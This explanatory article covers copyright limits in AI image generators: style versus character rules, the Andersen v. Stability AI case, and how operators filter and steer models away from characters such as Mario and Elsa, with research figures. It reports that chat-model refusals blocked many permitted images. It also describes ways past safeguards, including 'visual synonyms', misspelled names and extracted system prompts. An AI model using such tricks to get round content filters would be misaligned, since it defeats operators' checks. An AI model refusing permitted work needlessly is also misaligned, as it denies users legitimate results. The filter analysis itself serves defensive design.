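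The exception is also arbitrary for small studios. An illustrator who works under their own name is protected, while one who trades as a two-person studio may not be. An operator could instead ask whether most people who type a studio's name have one living person's work in mind. They probably do for Ghibli but not for Pixar. Staff would have to judge each studio and would get some wrong, but there are far fewer well-known studios than characters.

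### Four requests

Van Gogh died in 1890 and his paintings are in the public domain, so every rule in the table allows a request for "the sea in the style of Van Gogh." In *Unpacking the US Copyright Office's Third Report on Generative AI*, Groothaert (2025) gave DALL·E 3 such a prompt and within seconds got a picture that obviously resembled *The Starry Night*.

OpenAI's stated rule calls for refusing a prompt such as "a forest monster in the style of Axel Scheffler", because Scheffler is a living illustrator. If the user instead asks for a picture-book monster with thick outlines and bulging eyes, without naming him, the rule no longer applies, and a new monster drawn that way is probably lawful. The bigger risk with the first prompt is that the model will reproduce a protected character, not just imitate a style. Scheffler's most famous forest monster is the Gruffalo, so a model that has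 learned his style from captioned pictures may well produce tusks, orange eyes and purple prickles. The U.S. Copyright Office also separates style from protected content, and says copyright may offer a remedy when an "in the style of" request reproduces protected parts of a particular work.

OpenAI's 2025 rule allows prompts that name a studio, such as "my dog in Pixar style." Anyone is free to use rounded shapes, big glossy eyes and soft lighting. But asking for a toy cowboy instead of a dog will probably produce Woody from *Toy Story*, for the same reason that asking for a video-game plumber produces Mario. Neither "Pixar" nor "cowboy" is a problem by itself, so the operator has to check the finished picture. Anyone who sells the results as "Pixar portraits" has a separate trademark problem.

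"Me as a Simpsons character" is mostly a request for character design, though it too sounds like a style request, and it is the hardest of the four. Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* noted in September 2026 that image editors can already turn a photo into something that looks like *The Simpsons*. People recognise the show by how it draws its people, with yellow skin, an overbite and round, bulging eyes. A teapot drawn in the same style would look like an ordinary flat cartoon teapot, whereas one painted in Van Gogh's manner would be recognisable from the brushwork.

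That doesn't make every such portrait unlawful. A portrait of the user with the show's general features may not be substantially similar to any one of its characters. But a court could find that the combination of features copies protected drawings, and the answer may depend on details such as whether the model adds Marge's hair or Homer's stubble. A cautious operator would handle this prompt under its rule for characters. An operator that wants to allow it could permit portraits of the user and block images of the Simpson family.

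### The style claims in Andersen v. Stability AI

A US court may eventually say more about style. In January 2023 the cartoonist Sarah Andersen and other artists brought the first copyright class action against image-generation companies. The defendants are now Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway. The copyright claims are about copying the artists' works, including for training. In August 2024 Judge William Orrick found it plausible that a model could be an infringing copy and that distributing it could amount to distributing the works, according to JIPEL, a New York University law journal. Both theories depend on whether the model contains the works in some form, and winning on them would not make style protectable.

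The style claims are separate and target only Midjourney. The artists bring them under the Lanham Act, the main federal trademark law. According to the parties' *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026), filed in January, one question is whether Midjourney misappropriated the artists' "trade dress by generating images imitating their distinctive artistic styles". Trade dress is the overall look by which buyers recognise whose product it is, such as the shape of a Coca-Cola bottle. The other question is whether Midjourney misled people into thinking the artists endorsed its product or were connected with it.

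Both claims depend on what Midjourney's customers see. According to Midpage's *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the court held in June 2025 that the artists didn't need all of Midjourney's training data to argue them, because the comparison for trade dress requires only the generated images. The artists still have to show that the public connects a look with one source and is likely to be confused, which will be easier for some than for others. If they succeed, refusing artists' names would become a legal precaution for operators as well as a courtesy. The artists can no longer rely on unfair competition or the right of publicity, which covers commercial use of a person's name or likeness. Crowell & Moring's *California Federal Court Trims Lawsuit Against Stability AI, Midjourney, and DeviantArt* (2023) reported that Orrick dismissed those claims in 2023.

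The court had planned a trial for 8 September 2026, but there is now no trial date. In February 2026 Orrick moved the hearing on summary judgment, at which he could decide claims without a trial, from November 2026 to February 2027, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) reported. On 28 September he postponed it again, to 29 September 2027, when he will also consider whether the artists can sue on behalf of a class, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). Orrick wrote that he did not expect to grant any more delays.

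## Filtering requests, uploaded images and finished pictures

To block a character, an operator needs software that recognises it. OpenAI uses both input filters, which check the prompt or an uploaded picture before the model draws anything, and output filters, which check the finished image before the user sees it.

A parent might type "Elsa at my daughter's birthday party" into ChatGPT and attach a photo of the girl. The parent probably wants the heroine of *Frozen* next to the cake, but Elsa could also be the name of a cousin. A good filter would block a picture of the *Frozen* character and allow one of the cousin.

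### OpenAI's checks since 2023

When DALL·E 3 came out in October 2023, OpenAI listed five safeguards around the model. ChatGPT could refuse a request or rewrite the prompt, and blocklists held forbidden words. Classifiers, programs that sort text or pictures into categories, looked for prompts that broke the rules and checked the finished pictures. For characters, OpenAI named only refusing or changing "certain text inputs", and it admitted that it couldn't anticipate every case. It had output classifiers for sexual images and public figures, but didn't mention one for characters.

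In March 2025 OpenAI added a monitor for finished pictures, a model that handles text and images and was trained to reason about OpenAI's content policies. In Images 2.0, released in April 2026, separate classifiers screen the request first, and the monitor then checks the prompt, any uploads and the finished picture, according to OpenAI. By September, when Images 2.5 came out, OpenAI was using a language model for the early screening and also analysing the prompt and the upload together.

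These system cards describe the checks for OpenAI's safety policies in general but do not explain how they handle characters. The account below therefore covers what each kind of check could do about Elsa, and OpenAI's checks may work differently. The delays in the table are rough estimates.

| Check | What it examines | What it can't know | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | The prompt, the conversation and usually the photo | What the picture will look like | Little, because the chat model has to process the request anyway |
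| Blocklist or prompt classifier | The words of the prompt | What the photo shows, or what the picture will look like | Almost none for a list, perhaps a second for a language model |
| Upload check | The photo, sometimes together with the prompt | What the picture will look like | About a second |
| Output check | The finished picture, sometimes together with the prompt | Whether the user has the owner's permission | About a second, on top of the time the drawing took |

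### The chat model and the prompt check

In ChatGPT, a language model reads the user's request and decides whether to pass it to the image generator. It can use the whole conversation to make that decision. If the parent mentioned earlier that cousin Elsa is coming to the party, the model can infer that the name doesn't refer to the Disney character. If the meaning is unclear, it can reply with a clarifying question.

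The chat model's typical error is to refuse a request needlessly, because it has to predict from the words what the picture will show. In March 2025, OpenAI tested its system with and without the chat model's refusals. On deliberately difficult prompts, the refusals stopped a few more forbidden pictures but also blocked many more permitted ones. They made little difference on prompts modelled on everyday use.

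A blocklist is a simple filter that compares the words of a prompt with a stored list and refuses the prompt if it finds a match. The same prompt always gets the same answer, and staff can add a name within minutes of receiving a studio's letter. But the list matches only spelling, so an entry for "Elsa" also blocks prompts about a cousin named Elsa, the fashion designer Elsa Schiaparelli, and Elsa the lioness from *Born Free*. The operator could block only prompts that contain both "Elsa" and "Frozen", but then a birthday prompt that asks for the character without naming the film would get through. Mario, Ariel, Woody and many other characters' names cause the same problem.

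A blocklist also misses descriptions, such as a request for a video-game plumber that produces Mario. OpenAI's testers encountered the same weakness in 2023 when they tried to get sexual or violent images from an early version of DALL·E 3. They found "visual synonyms", harmless words that produce the same picture as a forbidden word. OpenAI concluded that it needed several layers of checks because no list of words would be enough.

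A prompt classifier or language model can assess the prompt as a whole, so it can tell a Schiaparelli portrait from a scene in an ice palace. The birthday prompt would still be difficult, because even a person reading it couldn't be sure which Elsa was meant. Most people who type it probably mean Disney's, so a well-designed classifier would block it and needlessly refuse the family with the cousin.

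### The uploaded photo

The photo raises two separate problems. It may show a protected character, and it certainly shows a real child.

The girl at a party like this one may well be wearing an Elsa dress, with Elsa balloons behind her. Rejecting every photo with *Frozen* merchandise in it would block a good share of photos from five-year-olds' birthday parties, but ignoring characters in uploaded photos would miss users who upload a picture of one and ask for the same figure in a new scene. Since the prompt may contain nothing suspicious, it makes sense to check it together with the photo, as OpenAI does in Images 2.5 to catch malicious edits. Balloons in the background matter less if the user only wants the light improved.

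An operator can compare an uploaded picture with fingerprints of known pictures, as OpenAI does to find known images of child abuse. This works well for copies of pictures on file, such as an official *Frozen* poster, but it cannot recognise a new drawing of Elsa. A classifier can recognise new pictures, but it makes more mistakes.

OpenAI's check for children shows how a filter can wrongly flag images. When OpenAI launched the GPT-4o image generator in March 2025, it didn't let users edit realistic photos of children. A classifier labelled each upload as containing no realistic person, a realistic adult or a realistic child. Photos with both an adult and a child were labelled "child". OpenAI tuned the classifier to give doubtful cases the same label, and in its tests about one in five pictures labelled "child" belonged in another group. That trade-off is reasonable for child safety, but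 a character filter tuned the same way would refuse many pictures that only resemble a protected character, such as pictures of girls with blond plaits.

At launch, then, the birthday request would have failed because of the daughter, even if the system had allowed Elsa. OpenAI said it would consider allowing such edits later, and its two 2026 cards don't mention the ban. A parent who gets a refusal may not be able to tell whether the daughter or Elsa caused it.

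Developers who build on OpenAI's models learn only a little more. OpenAI's developer guide, *Image generation*, says an error message can report whether the block came at the input or output stage and give a broad category, such as harassment or violence. The message doesn't reveal the filter's internal labels or scores, and the guide recommends showing end users a generic message. Giving so little detail makes the filters harder to get round, but it also makes needless refusals harder to contest.

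### The finished picture

Only an output filter checks the picture the user would receive. It can block the image of Mario that the user didn't ask for. It can also correct for a lenient input filter. If the operator lets the birthday prompt through and the model draws an ordinary girl with a slice of cake, there is no reason to block the picture.

To recognise a character, the filter needs examples to compare the picture with. One common method starts with an image encoder, which turns the picture into a list of numbers, much as a text encoder does with a caption. A second, smaller model then scores how closely those numbers resemble the ones for labelled examples, and the software blocks the picture if the score passes a threshold. OpenAI built DALL·E 3's filter for sexual images roughly this way. To filter characters, an operator would need examples of each one, preferably in varied forms.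 For Elsa, these might show her in both films, as a doll, as a pencil sketch and from behind. Disney could supply thousands of pictures, but the illustrator with the fox in a waistcoat might have only a dozen, and operators may not have asked for them.

A general model like OpenAI's monitor has probably learned what Elsa looks like from its training, so the operator would need to supply examples of the fox but not of her.

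One difficulty OpenAI had with its filter for sexual images would also affect a filter for characters. It first labelled its training pictures automatically, by whether the prompt was acceptable. But unacceptable prompts often produced acceptable pictures, and the wrong labels made the classifier worse. Similarly, an Elsa filter trained on every picture made from a prompt containing "Elsa" would learn to flag many characters who only resemble her.

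The second difficulty was that the filter missed pictures in which only a small area was objectionable. OpenAI's engineers made training examples by pasting small sexual images into harmless pictures. They pasted harmless patches into others so that the filter wouldn't just learn to detect pasting. They also had it check three overlapping parts of each picture instead of only the middle. Together these changes raised detection on a set of 64 hard pictures from 48 to 78 per cent. A character filter would need similar training, because a character may fill only a small part of a picture, as an icing figure of Elsa on a birthday cake would.

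Each operator has to choose how closely a picture must resemble a character before the filter blocks it. If the threshold for Elsa from *Frozen* is low, the filter typically also blocks other blond girls in pale blue dresses, and if it is high, the filter misses Elsa when she is drawn in an unusual style.

Even a filter that recognises Elsa perfectly can't determine from the picture whether her owner has permitted its use. According to Scenario's *Content Policy & Copyright*, the filters on outside companies' models, especially Google's, sometimes block game studios on Scenario's platform from generating their own characters, because the filters can't distinguish licensed use from infringement. An operator could solve this by linking the filter to a record of who may use which character, but only if the filter reports which character it found, and some filters don't. *Flux Content Filter*,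 a tool by the developer lucataco on the hosting site Replicate, checks for public figures and copyright concerns. In a sample result, it returns "true" for both without naming the person or the work.

A check with that tool usually takes no more than a second and costs about a tenth of a cent. OpenAI charges developers about 21 cents, roughly 200 times as much, for a square, high-quality picture from its GPT Image 2 model. Checking ChatGPT's three billion images a week at a tenth of a cent each would still cost nearly $3 million a week, though a company of that size would surely pay less. The delay matters more with small, fast models. FLUX.2 klein 4B, for example, can draw a picture in under a second, according to NVIDIA's *black forest labs / flux.2-klein-4b*, so a one-second check would at least double the wait.

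Users probably mind late refusals more than early ones. Scenario notes that prompt-based blocks happen quickly, while a check on a finished video, including its soundtrack, can stop the job when the progress bar is nearly full. This is a good reason to keep an input filter for obvious cases, even where the output filter would also catch them.

### Filters at other companies

Scenario has also compared the providers' filters, based on its customers' experience. It calls Google's Gemini the most restrictive, because it blocks many references to characters even when the user only wants a similar style. It describes OpenAI's model as very strict about real people but more flexible about fictional characters, and Recraft, a design-oriented generator, as the most lenient with characters. These are impressions rather than measurements, and Scenario warns that providers change their policies without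 notice. The comparison suggests that the same prompt for Elsa can fail at one company and succeed at another.

Scenario sells business customers a filter called *IP Detection*, which checks requests before generation for named characters, logos, public figures and the signature styles of named artists. Scenario says it charges one unit for the prompt and one for each uploaded picture, so the birthday request would cost two units even if the filter blocked it. The customer decides whether the filter blocks anything. A games company might want that option because it may be allowed to use some famous characters and not others.

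Bria trains its image models only on licensed pictures and presents this training data as the main protection. Bria's *Content Moderation* describes screening of uploads and results as an extra layer that developers have to turn on. A model trained on licensed pictures can still draw copyrighted characters, as CommonCanvas did with Spider-Man.

Adobe's *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters* bars people who contribute AI-generated pictures to its stock library from using a fictional character's name in a title, a keyword or the prompt. Adobe can search the titles and keywords, but it usually can't see a prompt that someone typed into another company's generator, so it has to trust contributors to follow that part of the rule.

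### One model in an app, an API and a download

The filters are separate from the model, so the same model can behave differently depending on how people reach it. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that DALL·E 3 had somewhat different safeguards in ChatGPT and in the API. The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3* reported that users of Microsoft's Bing Image Creator, which used the same model, generated SpongeBob flying a plane towards two skyscrapers that resembled the World Trade Center.

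Developers using OpenAI's current API can go through a chat model, as in ChatGPT, or send the prompt directly to the image model, which removes the first of the four checks. OpenAI filters prompts and pictures on both routes, and developers can choose between the standard setting and a less restrictive one. The developer guide doesn't specify whether this choice affects characters. When OpenAI introduced an earlier image model in the API, it said that the safeguards were the same as in ChatGPT.

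In *API Issue*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, some developers complain that the API blocked finished pictures as sexual even though ChatGPT produced one from the same text. ChatGPT may have rewritten the prompt, or its picture may have been less suggestive, because the model generates a new one each time. Either could also happen with copyrighted characters, so a single attempt is weak evidence of whether a generator blocks Elsa.

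Developers can't use OpenAI's free moderation model to filter out copyrighted characters. Its listed categories cover harassment, hate, illicit acts, self-harm, sexual content and violence, so it would not flag a picture of Elsa blowing out candles.

With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, and anyone with a suitable computer can run the model and decide whether to use a filter. Black Forest Labs, a German company, publishes several such models under the name FLUX.2. It supplies filters for infringing content in both prompts and pictures with FLUX.2 dev, according to the model description reproduced in Unsloth's *FLUX.2-dev*, but these are separate programs and the model works just as well without them. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) acknowledges that people can run open-weight models without safeguards,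 and that a developer can't recall every copy once a model is released. The company trained its models to resist some requests, but focused on sexual images of children and of people who hadn't consented, rather than characters.

Black Forest Labs therefore relies on its licences. Its *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms*, revised on 26 August 2026, require commercial users either to maintain filters that prevent "unlawful or infringing content" or to review the pictures for such content before distributing them. The company can require customers to use reasonable filters that it provides or endorses, and customers must cover it against claims over their pictures. Its *FLUX.2-klein-9B / LICENSE.md* requires the same choice between filtering and review of non-commercial users of a smaller model.

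The review option suits a design studio that makes 50 pictures a day and has someone who can recognise characters such as Elsa. It is impractical for an app with a million users, which needs a filter instead. The licence also doesn't specify how effective the filter must be, so a list of ten names might arguably count as a "content filtering measure", at least until a picture of an unlisted character led to a dispute.

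Enforcement is harder still, because Black Forest Labs can't contact users it doesn't know about. It may contact known users at random to check that they have filters or reviewers. Its official download page, *FLUX.2-dev*, requires visitors to share their contact details and accept the licence. Unsloth, a company that republishes AI models, offers the same weights without that step. The licence still applies to anyone who downloads them there, though fewer people will have read it.

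Black Forest Labs doesn't require filters for every FLUX.2 model. It released the two klein 4B models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows almost any use and doesn't mention filters. A company that builds a birthday-card app on one of them doesn't have to block Elsa under the licence, but the risk of legal action by Disney is probably the best reason to do so. It could use a ready-made classifier such as Shieldstral, which Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* describes as a small open-weight model that checks text and pictures against rules written in ordinary language. The company could easily write a rule against characters from *Frozen*, but would have to test whether Shieldstral can recognise them.

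## Steering the model away from a character

When a filter detects Mario in a request, the user gets a refusal. Someone who asked for a plumber jumping over a pipe, without having Nintendo in mind, would probably prefer a picture of a different plumber. An operator can provide one by changing the prompt, steering the model away from Mario during generation, or generating several pictures and keeping the least distinctive. A developer can also change the model itself, by training it not to produce the character or by leaving the character out of the training pictures.

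### Rewriting the prompt

In prompt rewriting, a language model uses the user's prompt and the operator's instructions to write a new, usually longer prompt. The image model receives only this new prompt.

ChatGPT worked this way with DALL·E 3. The leaked instructions that The Decoder published contain no rule against drawing copyrighted characters. They mention fictional characters only in a passage on diversity, which forbids ChatGPT to alter the characters' origins. Another extracted version, used by He and colleagues, does have such a rule. ChatGPT must not name, mention or describe copyrighted characters, even indirectly, and must instead describe "a specific different character with a different specific color, hair style" or other defining feature. The researchers adapted the text to stress copyright, and they warn that it may not match OpenAI's exact wording.

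Under that rule, a request for Mario should produce a description of somebody else, but in one example it produced a stout, middle-aged man of Italian descent with a red shirt, blue overalls, a bushy moustache and a red cap. The description omits Mario's name, but any image model that can generate Mario will generate him from it.

The language model has to avoid the character while staying close to the user's request. These requirements conflict when the whole request is "Mario", because the user asked for nothing besides the character.

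### The CopyCat test

To measure how well such methods work, He and colleagues built a test called CopyCat. It covers 50 popular characters from 18 studios and subsidiaries, including Batman, Elsa, Pikachu and Mario, and it gives each method two scores:

- **DETECT** is the number of the 50 characters that turn up in the pictures. The language model GPT-4V, which can also read images, looks at each picture and reports whether it shows a copyrighted character. A lower score is better.
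- **CONS** measures whether the user still gets roughly what they asked for. He and colleagues gave each character a general description, such as "cartoon mouse" for Mickey Mouse. Another model estimates the probability that the picture fits the description, and CONS is the average of the 50 probabilities. A higher score is better.

Without CONS, a generator that returned a grey square for every prompt would appear to perform perfectly. Pictures made from the characters' real names scored about 0.75, compared with about 0.33 when three letters in each name were scrambled.

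GPT-4V agreed with the majority of six human judges, who also wrote the study, on 82.5 per cent of 200 sample pictures, so a difference of one or two characters between methods doesn't mean much.

He and colleagues ran most of their tests on Playground v2.5, an open model from 2024. When the prompt was a character's name, the model drew about 30 of the 50 characters. When the prompt was a 60-word description without the name, it drew about 48 per cent of the characters, and five well-chosen keywords did nearly as well. Changing one random letter in the name cut the count to eight characters, and changing three cut it to one. A user who typed "Marjo" to get past a blocklist would probably not have got Mario from this model, unless a language model corrected the spelling first.

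Rewriting the names cut DETECT from 30 to 14, so nearly half the characters that the model could draw still appeared. The rewrites that failed contained more of the words that often appear near the character's name in captions, with an average of 0.67 of the top five such words, against 0.39 in the rewrites that worked. He and colleagues also made 100 rewrites for each character and ranked them by how close their embeddings (numerical representations of the text) were to that of the name. The closest rewrites produced 20 characters and the most distant ones 12.

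CONS rose slightly, from 0.75 to 0.80, probably because the longer prompts spelled out the general traits. This also shows that CONS is a limited measure, since a picture of some other cartoon mouse can score higher than the picture of Mickey that the user wanted.

### Negative prompts

A negative prompt lists things that the model should move away from while it draws. It relies on a technique called classifier-free guidance, in which the model makes two noise predictions at every step and the generator combines them. Sarna, Li and von Gablenz (2025), in *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting*, give the formula, which in slightly simpler notation is:

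ε = ω · ε(z, P₊) + (1 − ω) · ε(z, P₋)

- z is the unfinished, still noisy picture.
- P₊ is the ordinary prompt.
- P₋ is the negative prompt, which is normally empty.
- ε(z, P) is the noise that the model predicts in z when it reads the text P.
- ω is the guidance scale, a number that the operator sets. Sarna and colleagues used 7.5.
- ε on the left is the combined prediction.

With ω at 7.5, the generator takes 7.5 times the first prediction and subtracts 6.5 times the second. This exaggerates whatever distinguishes the prompt from the negative prompt. A higher ω pushes the picture further from the negative prompt. (Sarna and colleagues write that a lower ω does this, but their formula implies the opposite.)

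This example uses one invented number per feature of the picture to show how strongly a prediction favours it. Real predictions consist of thousands of numbers that don't divide neatly by feature, but the arithmetic is the same.

| Feature | "Video-game plumber" | Empty text | "Mario" | Result with an empty negative prompt | Result with "Mario" as the negative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cap | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3.85 | −1.35 |
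| Blue overalls | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 4.60 | 0.70 |
| Wrench | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.10 | 2.45 |

The negative prompt removes the cap and mostly keeps the wrench. It also nearly removes the overalls, although they are ordinary work clothes for plumbers and not unique to Mario.

The formula also explains why a negative prompt does little when the user types the character's name. If P₊ and P₋ are both "Mario", the two predictions are identical, and subtracting 6.5 times the prediction from 7.5 times the prediction leaves the prediction itself. The generator no longer exaggerates Mario's features, but it still draws Mario. In the CopyCat test, He and colleagues found that putting the name in the negative prompt cut DETECT only from 30 to 24. Rewriting the prompt as well, so that the two texts differed, cut it to 8. Adding ten keywords to the negative prompt cut it to 4, and CONS stayed at 0.81.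 The same combination reduced DETECT for three other models from between 25 and 34 without steering to about two for Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd IF and about five for PixArt-α.

### Why the operator has to identify the character first

The operator would ideally use one negative prompt for every request, but when He and colleagues tried "copyrighted character", the model drew 30 characters, the same number as without it. The phrase doesn't correspond to any particular look that the model could move away from. Listing every character's name isn't practical either, because the Stable Diffusion models of that period could read only 77 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. The operator therefore has to work out which character a prompt is likely to produce before steering the model away from that character.

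The main CopyCat results assume that every prompt calling for a copyrighted character has already been detected. In a separate test, He and colleagues mixed 200 descriptions of characters with 200 ordinary prompts and asked a language model whether each resembled a copyrighted character. The model caught 94 per cent of the descriptions and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the ordinary prompts. Searching a database of character descriptions for a close match worked slightly less well, catching 91 per cent and wrongly flagging 4 per cent. These are good results, but the test used detailed descriptions of famous characters. A prompt such as "videogame, plumber" gives the software much less information, and an obscure character may not be in the database at all. An operator should expect more misses than the CopyCat figures suggest.

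An operator that has identified Mario could refuse the request. Steering is better for the user when the identification is wrong, because they get a slightly odd picture instead of a needless refusal.

### A famous plumber, from request to picture

Suppose a user asks for "a famous plumber from a video game jumping over a pipe". A generator that combines rewriting with a negative prompt could handle the request as follows:

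1. A language model judges that the prompt will probably produce Mario.
2. It rewrites the prompt: "A tall woman in her sixties with a silver plait and a mustard-yellow boiler suit leaps over a copper pipe in a colourful platform game, holding a wrench."
3. The operator's software looks up Mario's keywords and sets the negative prompt to "Mario, red cap, moustache, blue overalls, white gloves".
4. The image model draws the new prompt while guidance pushes it away from the negative one.

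A user who wanted Mario gets a different character. The rewritten prompt also had to leave out the word "famous", because the only famous video-game plumbers are Mario and Luigi.

A user who would have accepted any plumber loses less, but the language model still chooses the figure's age, sex and clothes. The negative prompt also steers the image away from moustaches and blue overalls individually, although copyright covers only the combination.

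Sarna and colleagues found that, for some characters, a negative prompt made Stable Diffusion 3 draw only a background. This counts as a success if the only test is whether the character appears. In one comparison on Stable Diffusion 2, adding a negative prompt lowered their measure of how well the image matched the request by about 15 per cent.

### Drawing twenty pictures and keeping the plainest

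Chiba-Okabe and Su (2024), in *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization*, add another step to rewriting and negative prompts. Copyright gives broader protection to a distinctive design than to a commonplace one. They therefore have the generator draw many versions and release the one most like the rest. They call the method PREGen, and it works like this:

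1. A language model rewrites the user's prompt to remove references to protected characters.
2. It writes 20 variations of the rewrite, in four batches of five. Within a batch it can see its earlier attempts, which helps it to vary them.
3. The image model draws one picture from each variation, with a negative prompt each time.
4. The software uses an image encoder's numbers to calculate how far apart each pair of pictures is.
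5. The user gets the picture with the smallest average distance from the other 19.

For picture i out of n, the score to minimise is:

originality(i) = [sum of d(i, j) over all other pictures j] ÷ (n − 1)

Here d(i, j) is the distance between two pictures, which is one minus the cosine similarity of their lists of numbers. PREGen averages these distances, not the pictures themselves. If one of the 20 plumbers looks like Mario and the others vary, the Mario picture will usually be far from most of them, and the software will discard it.

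Chiba-Okabe and Su tested CopyCat's 50 characters on Playground v2.5, PixArt-α and Stable Diffusion XL. When the prompt was a character's name, 56.0 to 82.6 per cent of the characters appeared without intervention, depending on the model. Combining prompt rewriting with negative prompts reduced this to between 2.6 and 13.4 per cent, and PREGen reduced it to between 0.6 and 6.6 per cent. When the prompt was a description of about 50 words, around 27 per cent appeared without intervention. With PREGen, none appeared on two models and 2 per cent appeared on the third. Like He and colleagues, Chiba-Okabe and Su assumed that the operator already knew which character to put in the negative prompt.

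The drawback is the cost of making 20 pictures and throwing away 19. At OpenAI's developer price of 21 cents each, 20 pictures would cost $4.20. Ten pictures already did at least as well as ordinary rewriting with negative prompts, but they would still cost $2.10, which is expensive for one casual image.

PREGen can also backfire if the rewritten prompt still evokes the character. Chiba-Okabe and Su found that Stable Diffusion XL seems to associate the phrase "Italian plumber" strongly with Mario. If most of the 20 pictures show Mario, the software will pick one of him because it selects the most typical picture. PREGen's results may also stray further from the details of the user's prompt, and Chiba-Okabe and Su warn that always choosing the most typical picture could reinforce stereotypes. A request for a nurse, for example, would tend to produce whatever kind of nurse the model draws most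 often.

### Asking the model to be original

In December 2025, Sarna and colleagues at the reinsurance company Munich Re tried the much simpler method of adding requests for originality to the image prompt. In one version, which they call task instruction, they asked for "inventive shapes, different colors, and fantastical clothing". The other version, adapted from chain-of-thought prompting for language models, lists steps for the model to follow, ending with a check that the picture is legally distinct from the copyrighted one.

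An image model of this kind can't carry out a legal check, so any benefit from task instruction probably comes from phrases that suggest a different look. Sarna and colleagues suspect that the phrase about shapes, colours and clothing explains much of the effect. The phrase doesn't help with every character, because Pikachu is still recognisable in an unusual outfit.

Researchers tested CopyCat's 50 characters on three models and had people judge the pictures. On the two larger models, the share of characters that appeared fell from 78 to 2 per cent for Stable Diffusion 3 and from 66 to 4 per cent for PixArt. The researchers summarise this as a fall from 70–80 per cent to 2–4 per cent, although PixArt started below that range. Prompt rewriting and negative prompts had already reduced the rate to 10 per cent on both models before the new sentences were added. For Stable Diffusion 3, the further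 drop from 10 to 2 per cent means that one of the 50 characters appeared instead of five.

The sentences alone did little on Stable Diffusion 3 and PixArt. Task instruction lowered the rate from 78 to 72 per cent on Stable Diffusion 3 and from 66 to 60 per cent on PixArt. It lowered the rate from 68 to 6 per cent on the older Stable Diffusion 2, but Sarna and colleagues had chosen the wording by comparing five versions on that model.

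| Study and model | No steering | Rewriting | Rewriting and negative prompt | With the study's extra step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, Playground v2.5 | 61% | 29% | 9% | – |
| Chiba-Okabe and Su, Playground v2.5 | 79% | – | 13% | 7% |
| Chiba-Okabe and Su, PixArt-α | 56% | – | 5% | 2% |
| Chiba-Okabe and Su, Stable Diffusion XL | 83% | – | 3% | 1% |
| Sarna and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 2 | 68% | 12% | 4% | 0% |
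| Sarna and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 3 | 78% | 38% | 10% | 2% |
| Sarna and colleagues, PixArt | 66% | 32% | 10% | 4% |

Each percentage is the share of the 50 characters that appeared when the starting prompt named the character. The percentages are comparable within a row but much less so between studies. Two studies tested Playground v2.5 on the same characters without steering, and one found 61 per cent and the other 79. Different detectors or settings could explain the gap. In all three studies, though, rewriting and negative prompts produce the largest fall, and the additions make a smaller difference.

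### Results on newer models

All the models in the table date from 2022 to 2024, but newer ones evidently still need steering. The best evidence on them comes from *InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study by Alibaba researchers of five open-weight models from 2025 and 2026, including Qwen-Image-2512 and FLUX.2-klein-base-9B. It used about 500 prompts for each of five characters. Without steering, Doraemon appeared in 83 to 94 per cent of the pictures, depending on the model, SpongeBob in 72 to 91 per cent and Elsa in 22 to 67 per cent. The labelling was strict, so a figure with the wrong hairstyle didn't count.

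Wang and colleagues steer the model away from a character by changing the numbers that represent the prompt. A small classifier first checks whether those numbers indicate one of the five characters. If they indicate Elsa, the software replaces each word in turn to find which ones seem responsible, then removes the part of those words' numbers that lies in Elsa's direction. This is like walking north-east and subtracting the eastward part, leaving only the northward part. The software applies the change gradually, because an all-or-nothing rule would erase some harmless words and leave some risky ones untouched.

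The steering turned only 30 to 68 per cent of unacceptable pictures into acceptable ones, depending on the model. These figures combine characters with pornography and gore, so the rate for characters alone could be higher or lower. The complete system reached a safety rate of about 98 per cent, partly by blocking some prompts and stopping pictures halfway through when a second check still found a problem, which counts as safe even though the user gets no picture.

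Outsiders can't measure steering separately in commercial generators. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* covers 11 commercial generators as they were in March 2026, but a tester sees only whether a picture comes back and what it shows. If Mario isn't in the picture, the operator may have rewritten the prompt, or the model may have drawn him badly.

### Removing a character from a trained model

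Rewriting and negative prompts leave the model's knowledge of Mario intact. Concept removal tries to erase it by training the finished model a little further. A common approach picks a harmless substitute, called an anchor, and trains the model to respond to the character's name as it would to the anchor. With "a plumber" as the anchor for Mario, the quantity to minimise in the simplest case is:

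loss = ‖ε_new(z, "Mario") − ε_old(z, "a plumber")‖²

Here ε_old is the noise that the original model predicts, ε_new is the noise that the model in training predicts, and z is again a noisy picture. The double bars with the small 2 stand for the squared difference, as in ordinary training. Once the loss is small, the model should draw an ordinary plumber when given the name "Mario". Developers can add a second term that penalises changes in the model's response to other prompts.

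Choosing the anchor is harder for a character than for most things. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Erase but Preserve*, point out that "grumpy cat" can become "cat", but a highly distinctive character has no such obvious substitute. An anchor that is too general or too distant can leave the character partly in place or spoil the rest of the scene. "A plumber" is a doubtful anchor for Mario because, in a video-game setting, the model may still produce Mario.

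Their solution is to have a computer search for an anchor, a list of numbers that makes the model draw a figure with the character's broad outline but different details. They tested this on 80 animated characters, though again on an old model, Stable Diffusion 1.4. The characters appeared in 66.9 per cent of pictures without intervention, 11.1 per cent with negative prompts and 6.0 per cent with the constructed anchors. In that test, they replaced the numbers for the character's name with the anchor's and left the model's weights unchanged. Li and colleagues report that the anchors also improve existing methods that remove characters from the weights. The replacement requires a listed term in the prompt, however, so "a famous plumber" would probably not trigger it.

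### What else disappears with the character

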